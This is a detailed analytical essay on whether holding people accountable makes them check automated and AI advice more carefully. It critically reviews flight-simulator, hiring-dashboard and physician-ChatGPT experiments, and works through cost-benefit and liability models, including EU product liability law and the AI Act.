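Random assignment avoids these problems, so the null result for assigned accountability deserves more attention than the correlation. But the instruction may not have changed how accountable the pilots felt, in which case the experiment didn't test whether feeling more accountable affects checking. This is plausible because airline pilots, like physicians, already answer to others for their work, whereas students in a simulator normally don't. Alternatively, the instruction may have made the pilots feel more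 accountable without making them check more. The experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been present. A pilot could sincerely and convincingly describe a check that she couldn't have made. Researchers who want to know whether physicians checked a recommendation therefore have reason to rely on logs of what the physicians opened rather than on their recollections.

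### A reminder of responsibility and a warning about errors

Kupfer and colleagues used such logs in an experiment on AI-assisted hiring. Their 93 participants were mostly psychology and business students in Graz, Austria, with an average age of 23. Each played a personnel manager and used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard's first page rated how well each applicant suited the job. Further pages described the applicant's education, abilities and personality, and participants could also read a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

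The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it hadn't recognised the academic title "Magister". Participants could find the errors only by opening the detailed pages, and they had up to ten minutes for each job. The software recorded the time they spent, their clicks and the pages they visited.

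Everyone received a basic description of the dashboard. A third of the participants also read that similar systems had made errors and were told to check all relevant information before deciding. Another third read about the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. This group also read that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment, that "You are responsible for the selection decision", and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. They were never asked those questions, but did not know that until the end.

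This instruction did not increase checking, although it combined responsibility with process accountability and met several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Participants read it before they saw the applicants, did not know what answers the researchers wanted, and had no earlier decision to defend.

| Instruction | Said they checked because they felt responsible (1–5) | Said they checked because errors might occur (1–5) | Checking recorded by the software |
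|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 2.64 | 3.00 | Baseline |
| Warning about errors | 2.70 | 4.03 | More than baseline |
| Responsibility | 3.50 | 3.00 | No reliable increase |

The responsibility group's answers show why self-reports are a poor substitute for logs. The researchers used the statements about responsibility and errors to test whether participants had taken in the instructions, but each statement combined a claim that the participant had checked with a reason for checking. The responsibility group agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked because they felt responsible, yet the software recorded no corresponding increase in checking. They may have checked about as much as they would have anyway and given the reason they had just read. A survey asking physicians whether accountability makes them more careful could be equally misleading.

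Among the pilots, assigned accountability had no reliable effect on checking, but those who felt accountable checked more. In the hiring experiment, assigned accountability made participants report feeling more responsible but did not increase checking. The hiring result is stronger evidence against the claim that accountability causes more checking, because the instruction was randomly assigned. But it comes from one experiment with about 30 people per group, so a comparison between two groups could have missed a benefit smaller than roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The participants were also students with no careers at stake, and reading a paragraph about data protection law probably worried them less than a disciplinary hearing would worry a doctor.

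The warning about errors may have worked because it led participants to expect them. Kupfer and colleagues cite supporting experiments by Manzey and Bahner, in which people who had encountered a system's failures during training checked it more afterwards. But knowing that a system can err isn't always enough, since Skitka's students knew this and still followed most of the wrong directives. The warning in the hiring experiment also came with an instruction to check all relevant information, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

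Participants who checked more also chose better applicants, particularly when they checked where the planted errors could be found. The number of detailed pages they opened correlated with the number of suitable applicants they chose, at 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. For the chatbot transcripts, where they could not have found the errors, the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.22. These are again only correlations, and conscientious people may have both checked more and judged better. But the pattern fits the idea that checking helps when people look at information that could show the advice is wrong.

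Participants were poor judges of whether checking had improved their choices. Their ratings of how well they had chosen correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.23) with the recorded measures of checking. The group that read about errors rated its decisions more highly, but these ratings are weak evidence of whether it chose better applicants.

### Two smaller experiments

In a 2019 literature review, Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people's use of automation: the student experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, and a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. In the 2017 study, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task, in which errors can mean firing on one's own side or failing to spot an enemy. They used an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time.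 Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

The result suggests that accountability protected students against a bad aid, which is what its supporters would hope for in medicine. But the difference between the groups could have disappeared because students with the better aid did worse. If accountability made them distrust the 80% aid, it would have removed some of the benefit of better automation. With 52 people in four conditions, or about 13 in each if the groups were equal, a few unusual participants could also have had a large influence. The experiment measured errors, so it provides only indirect evidence that students checked more.

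Wilkins also noted that in the earlier research the experimenter was present as an authority figure. People tend to do what an authority in the room wants, so part of the apparent effect of accountability might have been obedience. This matters for hospitals because a physician usually reads the AI's recommendation without a superior present.

Wilkins had 40 people play a computer simulation in which they could share resources with an automated agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared, in their own scores and in the agent's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was his measure of accountability.

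That measure may be at fault, since feeling unprepared for an interview can make a person dread it. Wilkins called for a more reliable one. He also tested 11 outcomes. If they were independent and accountability affected none of them, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% threshold would still be 43%. Three such differences are harder to attribute to chance, although the three measures come from the same game and may be correlated. The experiment gives some reason to think that expecting an interview can change behaviour even when no one is watching. It does not show that people check advice more, because sharing resources with an agent is a form of cooperation.

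### From a gauge to a diagnosis

The best evidence that assigned accountability increases checking therefore comes from students who answered for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the hiring experiment, a general reminder of legal responsibility did not increase checking, even when students were told to expect questions later. One difference is that students in the flight task knew what result they would answer for, while those in the hiring task expected to explain their reasoning. Chang and colleagues also found an advantage for outcome accountability among forecasters. But the flight and hiring tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

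In these tasks, unlike in much of medicine, participants had a good way to find out whether the advice was wrong.

| Task | How to check the advice | How conclusive the check is |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight | Look at a gauge on the same screen | Completely, and participants know it |
| Choosing applicants | Open the detailed pages | Largely, for a missing qualification |
| Drug dose suggested by a language model | Look it up in a reference and compare it with the patient's record | Usually, if the record is up to date |
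| Category suggested for a mammogram | Look again, compare earlier images, ask a colleague | Often not, until a biopsy or a later scan |

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let p be the probability that the advice is wrong, q the probability that a check reveals the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

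p × q × L > c

Accountability increases the loss from an error (L), because the person has to answer for the error as well as live with its consequences. A warning about errors raises the person's estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong (p). Showing the person where to look raises the chance that checking will find an error (q), and putting the evidence on the same screen reduces the effort of checking (c).

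In a task like Skitka's, the aid's directives are wrong about 6% of the time and a glance at a gauge always reveals the error. If the glance takes one second, it is worthwhile if the person would give up at least 17 seconds to avoid the error. Suppose instead that a check takes a minute and reveals only one error in five, as might happen with a difficult scan. With the same 6% error rate, the check is worthwhile only if the person would give up at least 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, to avoid the error. Avoiding a missed cancer is worth far more than that, so a physician who weighed the two would still check. But a person needs much more motivation when checks are slow and inconclusive. People don't usually calculate like this, and a busy physician may be more aware of the lost minute than of a small chance of catching an error.

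Motivated physicians may still fail to find the error. A student can solve the problem by looking at the gauge, but a radiologist who looks at an image again may see the same thing as before. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, the AI tool changed readers' accuracy far more than their gaze. If the readers had trouble interpreting what they saw, accountability would have to do more than make them look longer.

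The flight experiments are most relevant to cases where a physician can quickly check whether the AI is right. For example, a language model may omit a penicillin allergy when summarising a patient's record. A physician who expects to answer for the prescription has a good reason to open the allergy list, and will find the error if she does. An accountable radiologist assessing a faint shadow on a mammogram often has no such list to consult, and may have to order another test to learn whether the system was right.

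## A randomised experiment on telling physicians who is responsible

Most participants in the flight and hiring experiments were students. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, studied licensed physicians. They compared four groups of 24 physicians in China, all of whom received diagnostic advice from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2). The groups differed in what they read about who was responsible for the diagnosis. Physicians who read that they alone were responsible did no better than those who read nothing about responsibility. Those who got a prompt whenever they disagreed with ChatGPT diagnosed more cases correctly.

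### One case from start to finish

The physicians worked online through ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, from the question bank of China's medical licensing examination. Two clinical experts reviewed the cases. Of the 96 physicians, 84 were 40 or under, and 76 had used AI tools for at least six months.

Before the first case, physicians in three of the arms acknowledged a statement about responsibility. In an invented example, the first case is a 45-year-old man whose stomach pain wakes him at night and eases when he eats. The physician diagnoses a gastric ulcer and rates her confidence at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. She then sees ChatGPT's advice, which suggests a duodenal ulcer because eating often relieves the pain of one. She rates her agreement with the advice and records whether the two diagnoses match. Because they differ, the software gives her the option to revise her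 diagnosis before moving to the next case, a step she would have skipped if they had matched. She changes it to a duodenal ulcer, rates her confidence again and submits her answer.

The arms differed as follows.

| Arm | What the physician read |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about responsibility |
| Full responsibility | The physician alone is responsible for the final diagnosis, whether or not AI was involved |
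| Equal responsibility | The physician and the AI system share responsibility equally |
| Dynamic responsibility | When the two diagnoses differ, a prompt to verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision |

Liu and Wu describe the responsibility structure as the only difference between the groups. However, according to the protocol they filed with the trial registry ISRCTN under the article's title, physicians in the dynamic arm also saw the AI's confidence level. The protocol includes no mention of such a display for the other arms. If ChatGPT was more confident when it was right, seeing its confidence level could by itself have helped physicians decide when to follow it.

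None of these descriptions mentions that physicians would have to explain their reasoning to anyone. The statements assigned responsibility, and physicians in the full arm also read that they bore the consequences, but the patients were fictional. Participants in Tetlock's experiments, by contrast, expected to defend their opinions in a taped conversation. The experiment therefore tests a weak form of accountability.

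The task also left little room for checking. ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the trial's registry entry, lists the whole session as about ten minutes, including the final questionnaire, which leaves less than a minute per case. Physicians who wanted to verify ChatGPT's advice could reread the case and the advice, but they had no patient record to open and could not order tests.

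### Accuracy in the four arms

The two main outcomes were the accuracy of the final diagnoses and calibration, the gap between a physician's confidence and her accuracy. Lower calibration values are better.

| Arm | Accuracy | Difference from control (95% interval) | Calibration | Difference from control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | | 0.150 | |
| Full | 0.596 | 0.004 (−0.089 to 0.098) | 0.193 | 0.043 (−0.038 to 0.124) |
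| Equal | 0.496 | −0.096 (−0.199 to 0.007) | 0.383 | 0.233 (0.139 to 0.326) |
| Dynamic | 0.717 | 0.125 (0.043 to 0.207) | 0.040 | −0.110 (−0.179 to −0.040) |

The physicians in each arm made 240 diagnoses in total. Based on the averages, about 142 were correct in the control arm, 143 in the full arm, 119 in the equal arm and 172 in the dynamic arm. Physicians given the dynamic prompt therefore made on average about one and a quarter more correct diagnoses than those in the control arm.

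Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy. One likely reason is that physicians in the control arm already assumed they were responsible. Liu and Wu conclude that the pressure of liability may not be enough to overcome cognitive biases. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports, because no physician in it faced any liability. The confidence interval is also compatible with accuracy rising by nearly ten percentage points, or falling by a similar amount.

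The equal arm was less accurate than the control arm, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The equal arm was also more poorly calibrated, and that difference was much clearer. Liu and Wu suggest that diffusion of responsibility explains this, though they did not measure it.

### What the calibration figures measure

Liu and Wu rescaled confidence from the 1–7 scale to a 0–1 scale and counted a correct diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0. They define calibration as the absolute difference:

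calibration = |confidence − accuracy|

A physician who rates her confidence at 6 has a rescaled confidence of 0.83. Her calibration score for the case is 0.17 if her diagnosis is correct and 0.83 if it is wrong.

The reported values are hard to reconcile with this definition. One step on the seven-point scale is worth 0.167, so an average of 0.040 over ten cases allows only 2.4 steps of error in total. The average physician in the dynamic arm got about seven cases right and three wrong. She could have scored 0.040 only by giving the highest confidence rating to nearly every correct diagnosis and the lowest to nearly every wrong one. Physicians who knew so precisely which of their diagnoses were wrong would presumably have changed them. If they had given every diagnosis the highest rating, the dynamic arm would have scored 0.283.

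The figures make more sense if the measure was a signed difference, confidence minus accuracy, so that a positive average means physicians were overconfident on average. The standard deviation in the dynamic arm, 0.084, also suggests this because it was more than twice the average. That spread is unremarkable if values fall on both sides of zero, but absolute differences can't be negative, so most physicians would have had to score almost exactly zero while a few scored far higher.

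On the signed reading, adding accuracy to calibration gives the average confidence in each arm.

| Arm | Accuracy | Implied average confidence (0–1) | Implied rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.742 | 5.5 |
| Full | 0.596 | 0.789 | 5.7 |
| Equal | 0.496 | 0.879 | 6.3 |
| Dynamic | 0.717 | 0.757 | 5.5 |

These ratings are plausible, but that doesn't prove that Liu and Wu used a signed difference. If they did, physicians in the dynamic arm were about as confident as those in the control arm, and their better calibration came almost entirely from their higher accuracy. The accuracy and calibration results would then be largely the same finding reported twice. The equal arm's poor calibration would come mostly from confidence, which was 0.137 higher than in the control arm, and less from accuracy, which was 0.096 lower.

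A signed difference also cannot show whether physicians knew which of their diagnoses were doubtful. A physician who is certain of a wrong diagnosis and has no confidence in a correct one would average zero, the best possible score, but would get 1, the worst, on the absolute measure. The absolute measure would be much more informative about whether accountability makes physicians notice their errors.

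### Small arms and late registration

With 24 physicians per arm and this much variation between them, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in accuracy of 13 percentage points. It could easily have missed a smaller benefit of full responsibility. Statistically significant effects in small studies also tend to be exaggerated. A difference between the dynamic and control arms of less than about eight points would not have reached significance, so the observed 12.5 points may well be an overestimate.

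Liu and Wu compared every pair of arms on both main outcomes, a total of 12 tests. A strict correction for that many tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. The dynamic arm's advantage over control in calibration (P = 0.003) and the equal arm's poorer calibration (P < 0.001) remain significant after this correction. The dynamic arm's advantage over control in accuracy (P = 0.004) is right at the threshold, and the full arm's advantage over the equal arm in accuracy (P = 0.047) is no longer significant.

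The confidence intervals account for variation among physicians but not among cases. Every physician saw the same ten cases, and one or two cases could have produced most of the effect. For example, the average gain would have been about the same if the dynamic prompt had raised accuracy by 62 points on two cases and had no effect on the other eight. The results might be quite different with another set of ten cases.

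The trial's registration is another weakness. Liu and Wu filed a plan with AsPredicted, a service where researchers record their hypotheses and analyses. They report doing this before collecting any data, but the protocol filed with the ISRCTN trial registry gives the timing only as "before formal analysis". They submitted the trial to ISRCTN in April 2026, nearly three months after it ended. The journal's editor accepted their explanation that they had not realised an online simulation needed registration, and judged the risk of bias to be low. The editor also warned readers that late registration does not stop researchers from changing their outcome measures. ISRCTN dates the first enrolment to 1 December 2025, before the ethics approval on 27 December. The earlier date might refer to preparatory work, or one of the dates might be a mistake.

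The equal arm sizes are also surprising. According to the published article, a computer assigned 105 physicians by simple randomisation, in which each person has an equal chance of joining any of the four arms, regardless of earlier assignments. Liu and Wu then excluded nine who had failed attention checks, which left exactly 24 in every arm. If the exclusions had nothing to do with the arms, the chance of this is about one in a thousand. The platform may instead have kept recruiting until each arm had 24 usable participants, which would be reasonable but would not be simple randomisation. In the abstract they first submitted, Liu and Wu reported randomising 96 physicians, and the protocol does not list failed attention checks among the reasons for exclusion.

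Exclusions on this scale probably do not explain the main result. If the dynamic arm began with 27 physicians and lost three whose accuracy was 30 points below the others', its average would rise by about three points, roughly a quarter of the reported difference.

### Did physicians check more carefully?

Liu and Wu write that their dynamic prompts may encourage "more careful scrutiny of AI recommendations", but none of the outcomes they describe measures scrutiny. They report no reading times and no record of what physicians looked at again. They also acknowledge that they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. The experiment therefore links assigned responsibility to accuracy without testing the steps in between.

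They did measure agreement (whether physicians endorsed the main points of ChatGPT's reasoning) and adjustment (whether physicians changed their diagnosis after seeing the advice). Both were higher in the equal and dynamic arms than in the control and full arms. Initial accuracy did not differ significantly between the arms, which is expected because physicians gave their first diagnosis before seeing the advice.

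The dynamic arm could have become more accurate without checking anything more carefully. Suppose a physician starts with five of ten diagnoses right and disagrees with ChatGPT on five cases. ChatGPT is right in four of these and she is right in one. If she accepts a share a of its advice in these disagreements, without being able to tell good advice from bad, her expected number of correct final diagnoses is

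5 + 4a − a = 5 + 3a

Accepting 30% of the advice gives her 5.9 correct diagnoses, like the control arm. Accepting 72% gives her about 7.2, like the dynamic arm. (The numbers are invented, but something similar will happen whenever the AI is right in most disagreements.)

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on how to present AI advice, in which the advice was right 75% of the time. Showing participants more detail raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9% because they followed the advice more often, but they did not become better at recognising wrong advice. Across all versions, participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, so they would have done better by following it every time.

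Physicians may be in a similar position. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of physicians using language models. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2025 trial by the same group and a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI access improved physicians' performance, but physicians with access did not reliably outperform the AI alone. If GPT-5.2 was right on, say, nine of Liu and Wu's ten cases, a physician who accepted all its advice would have scored 90%, far above the score in any of the four arms.

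The AI's accuracy on those cases is therefore needed to interpret the experiment, but the text of the article doesn't report it. The text also doesn't separate adopting correct advice from rejecting wrong advice, whereas *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* did so for its 46 physicians.

The equal arm makes it harder to attribute the dynamic arm's results entirely to greater acceptance of ChatGPT's advice. Physicians in the equal arm also agreed with ChatGPT and revised their diagnoses more often than those in the control arm, with no significant difference from the dynamic arm. Yet final accuracy was 22 points higher in the dynamic arm than in the equal arm (P < 0.001). If ChatGPT was right in most disagreements, more revisions should have helped both arms. Physicians in the dynamic arm may have been better at choosing which advice to accept, and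 the accuracy gap is the best sign in the data that the prompt improved their scrutiny.

This evidence is still only suggestive. The differences in initial accuracy and in revisions were not significant, but with 24 physicians per arm, the experiment could have missed a substantial one. Physicians could also revise to a diagnosis that was neither their own nor ChatGPT's. Those in the dynamic arm could have chosen well simply by accepting advice when the displayed confidence was high.

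### Easier work and better collaboration

After the last case, physicians rated how demanding the work had been (cognitive load), how effective their collaboration with the AI was, and how much of the credit for the diagnoses was theirs. Physicians in the equal and dynamic arms reported lower cognitive load and more effective collaboration than those in the other arms, and took less of the credit.

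Physicians who were checking harder might have been expected to find the work more demanding. A prompt could reduce the load by telling them where to concentrate, but accepting ChatGPT's answer would reduce it too. The credit ratings are also a little surprising for the dynamic arm, whose prompt told physicians to take responsibility for the final decision. (A physician can give the AI credit for a diagnosis and still expect to answer for it, so the two do not contradict each other.)

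The ratings are weak evidence of the quality of the diagnoses. The equal arm had the lowest accuracy and the worst calibration of the four, but its physicians thought they had collaborated well. A hospital that relied on staff ratings like these might conclude that sharing responsibility with the AI was a success.

### Accountability, advice to check, or a pause

The dynamic prompt appeared at a moment of disagreement, alongside the AI's confidence level. It asked physicians to verify the information and told them to take responsibility. Reading it before they decided may also have slowed them down.

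Other experiments have improved people's use of AI advice without mentioning responsibility. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) recruited doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States, 20 in each condition, to diagnose 30 written cases. A simulated AI gave a diagnosis and a confidence level for each case. After each case, the doctors saw the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Their trust influenced their next decision. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

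The researchers then had the AI add reasons for its diagnosis when the user's trust was low, and reasons the diagnosis might be wrong when trust was high. They also tested this approach on lay people answering school science questions. Across doctors and lay people, when trust was high, the reasons for doubt reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%.

Timing mattered in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, where doctors' accuracy fell when they saw supporting reasons on every case, whatever their level of trust. Liu and Wu's comparison was similar, in that a constant reminder of responsibility (the full arm) had no effect, while an occasional prompt (the dynamic arm) helped. People may stop paying attention to a message that appears every time. But Srinivasan and Thomason's messages depended on trust, while Liu and Wu's depended on disagreement, so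 each experiment supports the other only indirectly.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses by themselves. When trust was high, making participants wait ten seconds between seeing the advice and deciding made them less likely to accept wrong advice. When trust was low, a ten-second message before the advice saying that the AI was thinking did not help. Perhaps a pause is useful only when people already have something to think about. However, these participants were lay people answering science questions, and the doctors took part only in the tests of explanations. The software made users wait 15 seconds when it showed supporting reasons, so part of any benefit for doctors might have come from the wait.

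In Liu and Wu's experiment, a pause alone seems unlikely to explain the dynamic arm's results, because physicians in the full arm also had a message about responsibility to read before they confirmed each final diagnosis, and it did not help them. This also counts against responsibility as the explanation, since the full arm had the plainest statement of it. The dynamic arm also had a request to verify, the timing of that request and the AI's confidence level. The hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues fits this reading, since a warning to check for errors increased checking and a reminder of responsibility did not. Responsibility might still matter in combination with a request to check, but neither experiment tested this separately.

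A prompt that appears only on disagreement may also give the physician the impression that her diagnosis needs defending and ChatGPT's does not, much as a hospital does when it reviews only overrides. This would make her more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. When the physician and the AI make the same mistake, no prompt appears, and in Liu and Wu's experiment she moved straight on to the next case.

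Using such a prompt in a clinic would require physicians to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Liu and Wu also raise the possibility of alert fatigue, in which people stop noticing warnings they see often. Ten cases in ten minutes can't show whether a prompt would still work after a few months.

### What a replication would need

Liu and Wu published their article on 23 July 2026, and nobody seems to have replicated the experiment yet. A useful replication would show the AI's confidence to everyone or to no one, and would test the disagreement prompt with and without the sentence about responsibility. It would also have physicians report how accountable they felt, and record how long they spent on each case and what they reread. It would need more physicians, with about 100 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size that Liu and Wu reported.

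## What changes when the AI system or its maker is seen as accountable

In Liu and Wu's experiment, participants who read that they shared responsibility for the diagnosis equally with ChatGPT were worse calibrated than the control group. But a language model can't compensate a patient or lose a licence, so a physician who believes an AI system is accountable must be relying on the people behind it, such as a maker that would pay for a wrong output or a hospital that audits the system's logs.

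A physician who believes that the AI system or its maker is accountable could check its recommendations less. She has less to lose if the maker will bear part of the loss, and she may assume that a company with money at stake has tested its product well. She could also check more, because a log of the system's output will often record what she did with it, which makes careless acceptance visible. According to Dal Mas (2026), clear accountability frameworks for AI in healthcare make audits possible and foster trust in institutions. These effects could work against each other, since trust gives a physician a reason to skip the checking that audits encourage.

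### When a check is worth making

The rule applied earlier to the flight tasks, p × q × L > c, can make both predictions exact. Here the loss L is the physician's own, which may be far smaller than the patient's. If the hospital audits her, she also faces an expected penalty a for accepting advice unchecked, and the rule becomes

p × q × L + a > c

The figures in the table are invented, and their units are arbitrary. The chance of finding an error (q) is 0.8 and the cost of checking is 5 throughout.

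| Situation | Chance of wrong advice (p) | Her loss (L) | Audit penalty (a) | Gain from checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She alone is liable | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| She shares liability equally with the maker | 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 4 | No |
| She alone is liable but thinks the system errs half as often | 0.05 | 100 | 0 | 4 | No |
| She shares liability, and the hospital audits | 0.1 | 50 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
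| She shares liability, thinks the system errs half as often, and the hospital audits | 0.05 | 50 | 2 | 4 | No |

A physician who shares liability still checks unless her share of the loss falls below 62.5%. If she only shares liability, an expected penalty of 2 is enough to restore checking. The hospital could set that penalty by auditing one acceptance in ten and penalizing her 20 for each unchecked one it finds. If she also thinks better of the system, as she might when its maker answers for it, the expected penalty has to exceed 3.

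Traceability can also reduce the effort of checking. If the system shows which earlier scan it used for its recommendation, and this lowers the effort from 5 to 3, the physician will check under shared liability even without an audit (4 > 3).

Patients may be worse off even when a physician correctly believes the system has become more accurate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a physician who checks them all catches 80 errors and misses 20. If the threat of liability leads the maker to halve the error rate, and she responds by no longer checking, she will miss all 50 remaining errors. The error rate would have to fall to 2% for her to miss only 20 without checking.

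### Motives and choices that the model omits

The model leaves out concern for the patient, which no liability rule can transfer to a manufacturer. Suppose 60 of the physician's loss of 100 is distress at harming someone and 40 is liability. Halving the liability leaves a loss of 80, and she still checks (0.1 × 0.8 × 80 = 6.4). Shared liability would then mainly affect physicians whose biggest worry is being sued.

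Damage to a physician's reputation may be equally hard to share with the manufacturer. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, patients said a human must make the final decision and be accountable for it, however accurate the AI is. A junior doctor in the British study *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* feared that patients would blame the doctor if the software recommended an unnecessary invasive test. If physicians expect this, a contract that makes the manufacturer pay will remove only part of what they stand to lose.

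Another assumption of the model is that auditors can tell a real check from a token one. Suppose the physician can satisfy the audit by opening the patient's record for a second without reading it, which takes effort of 0.5. Under shared liability with an audit, a real check gains her 6 and takes effort of 5, for a net benefit of 1. The token check avoids the penalty of 2, for a net benefit of 1.5, so she chooses the token check, and the audit would appear from the log to have worked.

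A physician can also ignore the system altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence in NICU and PICU*, Choudhury and Urena (2022) argue that clinicians in intensive care for newborns and children may be liable both for following harmful AI advice and for departing from standard protocols. They expect these clinicians to follow the AI only when it matches their own judgement and the protocol. If so, leaving all the accountability with physicians would lead them to disregard the AI rather than check it more carefully, and sharing accountability could help patients whenever the AI was right and the physician wrong. Choudhury and Urena have no data on how clinicians behaved.

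### Sharing responsibility or dividing it

Responsibility can diffuse even when nobody is thinking about damages, because a physician may believe that somebody else has already checked the advice. If another reader caught 80% of the errors before the advice reached her, the chance that it was wrong would fall from 10% to 2%, and the gain from her own check would fall from 8 to 1.6. She could then reasonably check less carefully. But a manufacturer that answers for a system's average performance hasn't examined this patient's scan, so she would be wrong to treat its accountability for the product as a check on the case. Even with a real second observer, Skitka's two-person flight crews missed as many events as people working alone.

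Bagave and colleagues describe a debate over whether the parties to a medical AI system should share responsibility or divide it. They favour joint accountability for decisions made with AI, partly to stop people from looking for a scapegoat. Dividing tasks seems less likely to diffuse responsibility. For instance, the developer could answer for the training data and the logs, and the physician for whether the recommendation fits the patient.

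Liability can follow the same division. The gain from checking depends only on errors that a check would reveal. If the maker bore the loss from errors that no careful physician could have found, and the physician bore the full loss from the rest, her gain from checking would still be 8. Splitting every loss equally would reduce it to 4. A rule can therefore relieve physicians of blame for errors they couldn't have caught without weakening their motive to check. A court would have to decide which errors those were, often with hindsight.

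### A legal model of opaque and explainable systems

Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, use game theory to ask how liability affects a physician's response to AI advice. They compare two extreme kinds of system. The "Oracle" gives no reasons for its diagnoses. A physician who agrees with it when it is right, or rejects it when it is wrong, has no liability. If she rejects correct advice, she bears the full loss L. If she agrees with wrong advice, she bears a loss S, which may be smaller than L because the maker may share it. When the system is right with probability r, agreeing costs her (1 − r) × S on average and rejecting costs her r × L. She therefore does better to agree when

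r > S / (S + L)

A physician who is solely liable loses as much by agreeing with a wrong recommendation as by rejecting a right one, so she should agree with any system that is right more than half the time. If she shares liability equally with the maker, she should agree with any system that is right more than a third of the time. Wei and colleagues note that a system with an accuracy below 50% is unlikely to be certified. Agreeing every time is therefore safer for her than rejecting every time under either rule. Sole liability already gives her an incentive to agree, and shared liability strengthens it.

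Shared liability could make more difference when the physician has doubts about a particular case. Suppose the patient's history leads her to think that a normally reliable system has only a 40% chance of being right this time. If L is 100 and she alone is liable, agreeing costs her 60 on average and rejecting costs her 40, so she should reject the advice. If she shares liability equally, agreeing costs her only 30 while rejecting still costs 40, so she should accept it. In this case, shared liability gives her a reason to ignore the kind of doubt that accountability is supposed to make physicians act on.

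The other system, the "AI Colleague", explains its conclusions, and the physician alone is liable for the decision. She can agree every time or assess each recommendation herself. Wei and colleagues assume that her chance of spotting an error is k × r × E, where k is her diligence and E is how well the system explains itself, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Her chance of wrongly rejecting correct advice is (1 − k) × (1 − r × E). Independent assessment then gives her a lower expected liability than constant agreement when

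k > (1 − rE) / ((1 − r)E + 1 − rE)

For a system that is right 70% of the time, the physician's diligence has to exceed 0.5 if the explanations are perfect and about 0.81 if explanation quality (E) is 0.5. Wei and colleagues conclude that explainable systems encourage physicians to use their own judgement, while opaque ones encourage strategic agreement.

The size of the liability does not affect this threshold. The model has no cost of checking, so liability multiplies every term and cancels out. The explanations alone make independent assessment worthwhile, so the model doesn't show that sole liability makes physicians more careful. Liability would matter if checking had a cost. With perfect explanations, a liability (L) of 100 and a diligence of 0.8, independent assessment lowers the physician's expected loss from 30 to 17.4. She would assess the advice if doing so cost less than 12.6,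 or less than 6.3 if her liability were halved.

The formula also assumes that explanations help physicians find errors. In the study of 46 physicians described earlier, citations made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, warn that an explanation of an opaque system's output only approximates how the system reached it, and may mislead. Wei and colleagues would hold the maker liable when a careful physician couldn't have noticed that an explanation was misleading.

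### What the law assigns to makers and users

In most legal systems a physician is liable if she was negligent, that is, if she fell short of the care expected of a competent colleague. Hospitals often face contractual liability as well. The maker of a product is liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the maker wasn't careless. Wei and colleagues point out that a physician who agreed with an AI system could cite the agreement as evidence that she wasn't negligent, unless the system's error was obvious.

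The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Wei and colleagues think it is debatable whether a diagnostic system that misses a lesion is unsafe in this sense or merely performs poorly. They cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 member states between 2000 and 2016, under the old rules. Technical complexity makes such cases expensive, so patients may find it easier to sue the physician or the hospital. The revised directive partly addresses this by letting courts presume a defect in some cases where complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Even so, a physician who believes the maker will pay could be wrong about her own liability.

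The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm, while liability law compensates for it afterwards. As Bagave and colleagues explain, the Act classes healthcare AI as high-risk and requires developers to keep records of relevant events, give users clear instructions and make human oversight possible (Article 14). These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

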